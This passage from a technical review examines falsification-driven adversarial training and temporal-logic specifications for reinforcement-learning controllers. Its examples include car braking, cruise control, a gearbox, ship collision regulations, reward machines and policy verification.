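| Learned adversary | 2.70 | 3.59 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Falsification | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

In recorded traffic, the braking assistant had about 1,290 collisions per set of tests with no adversary, 760 with a learned adversary and four with falsification. Wang and colleagues last revised the paper in March 2023 and reported the same collision rates as in the July 2020 preprint.

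The paper doesn't report how much these rates varied across the ten seeds, so the 2.70% average could come from one policy that crashed in 27% of runs and nine that never crashed. This is less of a concern for falsification, because the learning curves show that its policies varied less between seeds than the others did, in both reward and unsafe following distances. Even so, the drop from 2.70% to 0.015% is far larger than most of the differences between training methods described so far.

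### Why falsification did better

Wang and colleagues argue that a learned adversary searches for low rewards rather than danger, whereas falsification keeps adjusting a scenario until it becomes dangerous. They add that a learned adversary cannot easily make the protagonist safer once it behaves well.

This can't explain the braking result, because the braking assistant's reward penalised only violations of the requirement. An ideal adversary with the negated reward would have looked for the same crashes as the falsification search. Yet training against the learned adversary left 180 times as many collisions in recorded traffic as training against the falsification search.

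The cruise control is a fairer test of the explanation, because its reward also penalised lagging. Training against the learned adversary cut the cruise control's collisions in recorded traffic by 29%, compared with 41% for the braking assistant. The explanation predicts a smaller reduction for the cruise control, but the cruise control also crashed so rarely to begin with that there were fewer collisions to prevent.

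At least three other differences could account for the braking result. The first is the graded margin. The falsification search scored near misses differently from safe runs, while the learned adversary's reward stayed at zero until a crash, and a rough calculation suggests that it saw few crashes. The protagonist trained for about 800,000 steps after the initial phase, or 1,600 full-length runs, and the adversary received one update for every ten of the protagonist's. If each update used the same amount of simulation, the adversary learned from around 160 runs. About ten of those would have ended in a crash at the 6% rate that the policy trained without an adversary had in random traffic. The real number may have been higher, since an adversary causes more crashes as it improves, but it was probably too small to train a neural network well. The learned adversary also stopped helping once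 the protagonist drove well, which fits this explanation because crashes were even rarer by then.

The results for the protagonists also show how much a graded signal can matter. The braking assistant and the cruise control used the same simulator and inputs, but with no adversary, the cruise control, which had graded penalties for distance and speed, crashed about one-nineteenth as often. This difference is much larger than the improvement the learned adversary achieved with either system.

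The search methods also differed. Falsification ran a whole search after every ten updates of the protagonist, whereas the learned adversary took a single step. The paper counts only the protagonist's training steps, so its learning curves leave out the simulations inside the search. The braking assistant reached a perfect score in half the training with falsification, but the curves don't show whether this took less computation overall. Falsification also supplied ten scenarios at a time, which may have protected against overfitting, as Vinitsky and colleagues' populations of adversaries do.

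Finally, the falsification search controlled the starting gap, whereas in the other scenarios the gap was random, up to 40 metres beyond the safe distance. If most crashes happen when the cars start close together, controlling the gap alone could produce many more useful scenarios.

The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Separating their effects would require giving the learned adversary the margin as its reward, then control of the starting gap, then as much simulation as the search used, and measuring the collision rate after each change. The result is good evidence that the combined changes work better than a lightly trained adversary with an all-or-nothing reward, but weak evidence that the negated reward was the problem.

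The experiment also did not use temporal logic's ability to specify the order of events. Its requirement was "never collide and never reverse," which the braking reward expresses in one line. Wang and colleagues left traffic rules like the one on overtaking to future work, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) has since applied the approach to navigation rules for ships.

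### Learned adversaries with a margin as their reward

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can also use a margin as its reward. Akazaki and colleagues built such adversaries and compared them with two standard search methods, the cross-entropy method and simulated annealing. All the methods minimised the same margin, so the comparison helps show whether the cross-entropy method is simply better at searching.

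Reinforcement learning works best with a reward at every step, whereas the margin of an "always" formula depends on the worst moment of the whole run. Akazaki and colleagues handle this by giving the adversary

$$r_t = e^{-\rho_t} - 1$$

at each step, where $\rho_t$ is the margin of the part after "always". Exponentials make the smallest margin dominate the sum. For the run with gaps of 12, 6, 1.5 and 4 metres, the four exponentials add up to 0.244, and the step with the gap of 1.5 contributes 0.223 of that. Taking minus the logarithm of the sum gives 1.41, close to the true margin of 1.5. The adversary therefore gets feedback throughout the run while still aiming mainly at the worst moment.

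They tested this on a simulated car with an automatic transmission, where the adversary controls the throttle and brake. For each requirement, every method had 20 attempts of up to 200 simulations each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that found a violation, for five of the nine requirements. A3C and double DQN are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Requirement | A3C | Double DQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
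|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always stays below a limit | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Engine never runs fast outside fourth gear for 20 seconds | 95 | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| If engine speed stays low for a time, road speed then stays low | 100 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Speed leaves a given band within 25 seconds | 80 | 95 | 90 | 75 |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in first | 75 | 10 | 20 | 85 |

Reinforcement learning did better than the other two methods on most of the requirements, probably because it can react during a run, while they choose the whole sequence of inputs in advance. The main exceptions were rules about gears. A car is either in first gear or not, so a margin for "in first gear" can't show how close the car is to meeting that condition, and Akazaki and colleagues suggest this made reinforcement learning less effective. Double DQN also tended to choose extreme inputs, which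 don't break these rules.

On the gearbox problem, a learned adversary often beat the cross-entropy method when both had the same graded signal. If this carries over to driving, the choice of search method alone is unlikely to explain Wang and colleagues' result. The margin, the starting conditions and the small amount of adversary training would be more likely causes. But a gearbox is a different problem from driving, and each method was scored at the time-step length that suited it best.

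### Adversaries that react

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, also train an adversary on a margin, but their goal is an adversary that still works after engineers change the system it tests. Its reward is zero until the end of the run. It then receives the margin of the negated requirement, provided it has kept its own constraints (the ranked constraints described earlier, from the group's later paper). The adversary gets one graded number per run, which is less feedback than Akazaki and colleagues give but works for formulas that don't begin with "always".

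Their motivating example is a chase on a grid. A falsification tool might find that moving up three times and left twice traps the fleeing agent in a corner. If the agent starts somewhere else, the same five moves don't trap it. A policy that observes the agent's position can adapt. On a 4×4 grid, their trained adversary caught the agent from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for adversaries that followed random policies. Its success rate rose slightly, to 72.5%, when the agent moved three or four squares at a time instead of the two it had moved in training. The rate was 70% on a 5×5 grid but only 9% on a 10×10 grid. The adversary's skill therefore carried over much better to small changes than to large ones.

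The margin can also show that a counterexample still holds after the system changes. Suppose the adversary makes a car come 2 metres closer than the required distance. If engineers then modify the car's controller, and the gap in the new run always differs from the old one by less than 2 metres, the new controller also breaks the rule.

Reusable adversaries could be useful in a training loop, where every update changes the protagonist. A fixed list of accelerations may stop causing a violation once the protagonist has learned to handle it, so Wang and colleagues have to keep searching for new ones. An adversary that reacts to the protagonist might need only a little more training after each update. Qin and colleagues didn't try this, as they tested hand-written controllers and never retrained them.

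In their version of the cruise-control problem, the adversary drove the leading car and had to keep its speed between 0.1 metres per second and the speed limit. The requirement was that the two front bumpers stay at least 4.7 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 16 centimetres between cars 4.54 metres long. The adversary made the car behind violate this requirement in about 55% of runs. In a second test, the adversary changed lanes in front of another car and caused a collision in 71% of runs after 106 training runs, and in 76% after 371. It had to be ahead of the other car before changing lanes, because otherwise it could always win by driving into that car's side.

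### Repairing a policy from its counterexamples

Once a search has found violations, the protagonist has to learn from them without getting worse at what it already does well. Wang and colleagues continue training on the new scenarios. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) make smaller, more targeted changes to a finished policy.

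The search for failures uses Bayesian optimisation, which suits simulations that take a long time to run. After each test, the search updates a statistical model that predicts the margin for untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the conditions with the largest expected reduction in the lowest margin found so far. For a pole balanced on a cart, the conditions include the starting state, the pole's mass and length, and the strength of the cart's motor. The search excludes the region around each failure it finds so that it must look for different ones.

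For each failing run, the method finds the first state where the policy's action breaks the requirement. It trains a helper policy from the states just before that point, using the task reward plus a weighted margin. It then adjusts the original policy to act more like the helper in those states, while PPO's limit on each update keeps its other behaviour close to the original.

The table shows how many failures the search found in 200 tests of each policy. The numbers for the original policy are averages over 20 searches.

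| Task | Original policy | New policy with a penalty for violations | New policy, failing runs only | New policy, ordinary and failing runs | Refined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The 89 failures reported for the refined pendulum policy may be a misprint, since according to the paper's text, the search found no counterexamples in any refined policy. On the other three tasks, refinement removed every failure the search could find. It also took fewer steps than training a new policy on both kinds of run. For the walker, refinement took 2.8 million steps and training a new policy took 8 million, although the first number seems to leave out the original policy's training.

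The second column is the most relevant to adversarial training. Adding a penalty for violations to the protagonist's reward, without searching for failures, made no difference on any task, because the policy still couldn't handle conditions it had never met in training. A correct reward for the protagonist is therefore not enough by itself, and much of the improvement comes from the scenarios that the search supplies.

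The lunar lander can also fail the requirement while earning a high reward. In some failing runs, the craft landed smoothly and earned a reward above 200, but it landed too far from the flags that mark the landing area. An adversary that looked for low rewards would have missed these runs.

However, the method handles only part of what temporal logic can express. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that it can't deal with requirements about time, because their statistical model needs a smooth function of the run. One of their "safety" requirements, for the pendulum, is only a minimum total reward.

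Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta also depart from the margin rules when they combine conditions. In one of their examples, a lander below 5 metres must not tilt further than −0.5. "If low, then upright" means the same as "not low, or upright", so its margin is the larger of the height minus 5 and the tilt plus 0.5. At a height of 1 metre and a tilt of −0.3, these are −4 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.2 and the lander is safe. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead add the two numbers and treat a negative total as a violation. The total is −3.8, so the search would report a failure that didn't happen. They rescale the variables first, but dividing the height by its range of 10 still gives a total of −0.2.

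A later paper by Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to several policies that act together.

Both training methods still need a harder test. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta checked their refined policies with the same kind of search that had found the original failures, so a different search might find others. Wang and colleagues tested on recorded and random traffic, and left out falsified scenarios because any policy would score badly on them. Their collision rates therefore describe traffic that wasn't designed to cause a crash, and don't show how long a new falsification search would take to make the finished policy fail, which is the kind of test that exposed weaknesses in the Go programs.

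## What a formal requirement leaves out

An adversary can use a formula such as "never collide" with little change. Most traffic rules need more adaptation because they apply only in certain situations. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, a 2025 preprint published in *Ocean Engineering* in 2026, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues trained a simulated ship to follow such rules.

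The rules come from the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two ships are on courses that could lead to a collision, the regulations determine which of them must give way. The experiment covers three situations in which the trained ship has this duty: crossing another ship's path, meeting one head-on and overtaking one. With times in seconds, the formula for each is roughly

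$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{encounter} \rightarrow (\mathbf{F}_{[60,\,135]}\,\text{turn} \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[60,\,210]}\,\text{clear})\big)$$

If an encounter lasts for at least 60 seconds, the ship must change course by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds. Within 150 seconds, it must also no longer be on a collision course.

In each training round, the algorithm draws 16 starting situations at random. For each one, it tries up to 320 movement sequences for the other ship, looking for one that makes the trained ship break a rule. The algorithm then trains that ship on the latest 1,024 scenarios. To make this search useful, Müller and colleagues had to add several things that aren't in the formula.

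### Vacuous satisfaction

A ship can satisfy the formula without ever giving way if it has no encounters. This is vacuous satisfaction, which means meeting an "if A then B" requirement only because A never happened. It is usually called antecedent failure in the literature on checking hardware and software designs, which includes *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010).

Searching for the lowest satisfaction margin can lead to runs that don't test the trained ship. For a requirement of the form "if A then B", the ordinary margin is the larger of the margins of "not A" and B. Suppose that in one run the other ship passes harmlessly and comes within 3 seconds of counting as an encounter, so the margin is 3. In another run there is a real encounter, and the trained ship turns away with a margin of 5. The search selects the harmless run, even though the trained ship doesn't have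 to do anything in it.

Müller and colleagues therefore compute two margins. The input margin $\rho_{\text{in}}$ measures how far the run is from an encounter, and the output margin $\rho_{\text{out}}$ measures how well the ship responds once there is one. The search minimises

$$\begin{cases} \rho_{\text{in}} + M & \text{if no encounter occurs} \\ \rho_{\text{out}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

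where $M$ is a large number. If $M$ is 1,000, the harmless run scores 1,003 and the real encounter scores 5. The search now works towards an encounter first, and only then towards a bad response.

The same problem affects the evaluation of finished policies. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through both marked squares and the other avoids "act", so both satisfy the formula.

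To test whether the reset rule mattered on a given route, Bacchiani makes resetting impossible in the formula, which turns the rule into "never step on act". The route that avoids "act" still passes, so the rule didn't matter there, while the other route fails. Because the environment sometimes gives the agent no choice, Bacchiani also calculates how often the rule would not matter under the successful policy that exercises it most.

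Avoiding the situation isn't necessarily a fault. A ship that keeps out of other ships' way may be well sailed, but its voyages provide no evidence about what it would do if it had to give way.

### Putting metres, angles and speeds on one scale

Mixing units in a formula can also hide part of it from the search. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the margin is

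$$\max(4000 - \text{rpm},\ \text{speed} - 20)$$

At 3,000 revolutions per minute and a speed of 30, the margin is the larger of 1,000 and 10. Slowing the car to 25 brings it closer to a violation but leaves the margin at 1,000, so the search gets no information about the effect of speed. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise the 1,000 to 60,000. One remedy is to use a learning algorithm to choose which part of the formula to target at each stage, and changing units had almost no effect on the resulting search.

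Müller and colleagues convert everything to time instead. They divide distances by the ship's top speed of 15 metres per second, angles by its fastest turning rate of 0.015 radians per second, and speeds by its greatest acceleration. Suppose two conditions for an encounter hold, one by 150 metres and the other by 0.3 radians. When the conditions are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two, which in raw units is the angle, as it almost always would be. After conversion, the distance margin is 10 seconds and the angle margin is 20, so the distance determines the combined margin.

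The conversion is rough. A ship that still has to turn 20 degrees is 23 seconds short by this measure, but from a straight course it would need about 53 seconds, because it needs a full minute to reach its fastest turn. The numbers are comparable enough to guide a search, but they are not the actual time left before a violation.

### Rules for the adversary

Suppose the trained ship turns to pass behind a ship that is crossing its path, and the other ship then slows down and turns into it. We learn nothing about the trained ship's seamanship from the collision. Hand-built rewards deal with this through blame terms, which assign fault after each collision. Müller and colleagues prevent it by making the adversary obey the regulations too.

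The adversary must hold its course and speed when the trained ship is crossing its path or overtaking it. In a head-on meeting, both ships have to give way, so the adversary turns about 20 degrees to starboard, holds that course and then returns to its original one. Before an encounter begins, the adversary can manoeuvre freely within its physical limits.

This makes violations informative, but it also means the trained ship never practises with another ship that breaks the rules during an encounter, as real ships sometimes do. The formula also leaves out the opposite duty, to hold course while another ship gives way.

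### Rules that conflict

The experiment has only two ships because the rules can contradict each other when there are more. Suppose one ship is overtaking the trained ship, which must therefore hold its course and speed, while a third ship crosses from a direction that requires the trained ship to turn. The trained ship then breaks a rule whatever it does. An adversary controlling both other ships could create this situation repeatedly, and training on it would be as useless as training on a road crossing where no driver could stop in time.

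A formal requirement for several ships would need to establish which duty takes priority. Müller and colleagues point out that, for continuous motion, it is still hard to prove that a set of rules can always be met, even when the model of the ships is simple.

Rules that are compatible in general can also be impossible to follow together from a particular position. The search checks that the adversary obeys its own rules, but not that the trained ship is able to obey the rules it is tested on, so some of the violations it finds may be unavoidable.

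### What the ships learned

Müller and colleagues compared ordinary training on random encounters with falsification-based training, which they ran with three search methods. They trained ten ships with each method and tested them on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 falsified ones. The last column gives the range across the three search methods.

| | Random training | Falsification training |
|---|---|---|
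| **Random encounters** | | |
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Complied where a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Complied, counting vacuous cases | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| **Falsified encounters** | | |
| A rule applied | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Complied where a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Complied, counting vacuous cases | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

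Every method complied in over 95% of random encounters, but that figure includes vacuous cases, in which the ship did not have to give way. When they had to give way, the ordinarily trained ships broke the rules more than a fifth of the time, about twice as often as the others.

Leaving out the vacuous cases also has a drawback, because a ship's own policy affects whether an encounter develops. The falsification-trained ships got into many more encounters. As a share of all random runs, violations fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%, which is no more than the typical variation between seeds. A shipping company that cares about violations per voyage would see little benefit in ordinary traffic.

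The falsified encounters provide stronger evidence, since violations there fell from 42% of all runs to 13%. However, the test scenarios came from the pools that the falsification-trained ships had practised on. Because there were 30 such ships, each had probably met only a small part of the test set, but all had practised on similar scenarios. The comparison also doesn't include a new search against each finished ship. All the ships trained for 20 million steps, but that figure excludes the simulations used by the search, which could run to 5,120 per round.

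The large fall in goal-reaching is a serious drawback. The falsification-trained ships made wider evasive turns, and Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal. With more time, some of these ships might have reached the goal, which is about 10 kilometres away. A run lasts 20 minutes, and the trip takes nearly 17 minutes in a straight line at the top of the ship's preferred speed range.

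The trained ship's own reward also influences this trade-off. It still had to be designed, because the formula removed that need only for the adversary. The reward has seven terms with hand-set weights: progress towards the goal, control effort, heading, speed, reaching the goal, coming too close to the other ship and breaking the regulations. Progress earns 0.0003 per metre, or about 3 for the whole trip, the same as the bonus for arriving. A ship that runs out of time near the goal therefore still collects much of the reward. The formula appears in only one of the seven terms, as a penalty that can arrive 210 seconds after the encounter began.

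### Turning formulas into the protagonist's reward

A formula that also supplied the protagonist's reward would remove most of the objection to the negated reward. The obstacle is that a reward based only on the current state has no memory, so it can't depend on whether the agent visited A before B.

A reward machine provides that memory. It is a small set of stages, such as "A not yet visited", "A visited" and "B visited after A", with rules for moving between them. The policy observes the current stage as part of its state, and the reward depends on the stage.

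Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, construct such machines automatically from formulas with time limits. Whenever an event starts a time limit, the machine adds a clock to its memory. They tested the method on a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each task, a chosen part of the cart, arm or hand had to move far to one side and then far to the other without crossing an outer boundary. A harder version also required that part to return to the centre within 30 steps of reaching either side.

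On the easier version, policies trained with the reward machine soon satisfied the formula in every test run. On the harder one, they did so in all or nearly all runs, while policies rewarded with the satisfaction margin did much worse. Those policies had to rely on past observations or a network with memory, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the reward from that of the machine's memory.

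The harder task also avoids vacuous satisfaction. The rule about returning to the centre applies only after the robot has reached one of the sides, but a separate part of the formula requires it to reach both. Requiring the "if" part of a rule to happen is a simple remedy when the designer wants it to happen, but requiring near-collisions between ships would make little sense.

Bozkurt and colleagues proved that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty, but no policy can reach exactly 1 on their own test tasks, so the theorem holds for them only vacuously. A run earns the maximum only if it collects the full reward at every step, and a task that begins with "eventually reach the target" gives no reward until the robot gets there. The machine's memory is also limited to a fixed number of entries, 50 in the experiments, and a formula that starts many overlapping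 time limits could fill it.

Other reward machines still leave the designer to choose the rewards. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), formulas detect events, and the designer sets the reward for each event. The reward machine helped in a grid world where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. On the largest grid, the average score was 0.98 with the reward machine and 0.20 without it. A score of 0.20 is about what one success in five training runs would give.

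A second task shows that poor reward choices can still cause trouble. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after visiting A and 10 while in B. Some policies kept collecting 2 per step and never went to B. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues had to notice this problem and write a formula to fix it, which ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps. The policy then learned the whole task in all ten training runs.

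Neither of these studies trained against an adversary. A formula can also be too easy to satisfy if it is the only source of reward. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must periodically return to its charging station. The robot can satisfy this rule by never leaving. The rule becomes useful only when the robot has another goal, such as collecting objects, and then someone has to decide how to combine the two.

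### Refining an incomplete specification

A specification can be correct and still give a learning algorithm too little guidance. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which revises specifications for tasks of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one". When the policy fails too often at some stage, AutoSpec examines its successful and failed runs and tries four changes in order:

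- It removes unreachable parts of the target region and adds places where runs failed to the region to avoid.
- It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs.
- It restricts the starting region to positions from which runs succeeded.
- It looks for another route through the stages already in the specification.

In one test, the target region included a room that trapped the agent. Removing that room from the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another, adding a waypoint raised the rate from 20% to 90%. On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, but training time also rose, from 240 seconds to 390.

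AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that spread its effort over all the stages at once, some stages had no successful runs, so AutoSpec couldn't improve them.

The AutoSpec paper proves that every run that satisfies the revised specification also satisfies the original. AutoSpec can therefore make a specification stricter but can't permit anything the original ruled out. The proof doesn't cover requirements that people forgot. If the original specification doesn't mention pedestrians, the revised one will protect them only if hitting one happens to stop the robot from reaching its target.

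AutoSpec also works against the aim of adversarial training in one respect. It narrows the starting region to exclude positions from which the policy fails, whereas an adversary would choose those positions to give the policy more practice. Excluding a position makes sense if no policy could succeed from it, but the current policy's failure doesn't establish that.

### Finding no violation and proving there is none

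Even a complete and well-scaled formula doesn't specify how to establish that a policy satisfies it. A falsification search gives a definite answer only if it finds a violation. Random tests that find no violations at least allow a statistical estimate. If the 28,037 scenarios in which Wang and colleagues' cruise control never crashed were a random sample of real traffic, the true collision rate for one policy could still be about one in 9,000. A falsification search that finds no violations doesn't support even that kind of estimate, because it doesn't sample scenarios at random.

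Verification means trying to prove that every possible run satisfies the formula. Manganaris and colleagues describe several ways to attempt this for neural-network policies. One of them, reachability analysis, calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach from a given set of starting states. If the calculated gap to the car in front always stays between 0.4 and 9 metres, the two cars cannot collide under the assumed model. A range of −0.3 to 9 metres would be inconclusive, because the negative values may come from enlarging the region to simplify the calculation.

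Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the states from which a controller can stay safe against the worst permitted disturbance. Like H-infinity control, it solves a zero-sum game, but its solution covers the whole state space instead of only the attacks that a learned adversary finds. The standard method computes this solution on a grid, which quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. The simulated ship has five state variables (two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate), so a grid with 100 values for each has 10 billion cells. A grid for two ships has $10^{20}$. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger systems, but the approximation may be wrong in the states that matter most for safety.

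A third kind of proof uses a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. If the number is negative at the start and the system's dynamics never let it rise to zero, the system stays safe. A network can learn such a function from examples, but a separate check has to confirm that the function has the required property everywhere, including between the examples.

According to the survey, most methods that calculate reachable regions have worked only on small simulated systems, such as simplified cars and quadcopters, and need accurate models without randomness. Falsification needs fewer assumptions and works on larger systems, so it is more practical inside a training loop. A proof also applies only to the model and formula it uses. If the model has the wrong friction, the real robot may still fall, and if the formula holds vacuously, the proof may not cover the situation people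 care about.

For deployed ships, Müller and colleagues suggest a safeguard that checks each action and switches to a proven backup controller when the learned policy is about to break a rule. An earlier safeguard for ships works with a fixed list of actions. Extending it to continuous steering and acceleration, without making the ship too cautious or the calculations too slow, remains an open problem.
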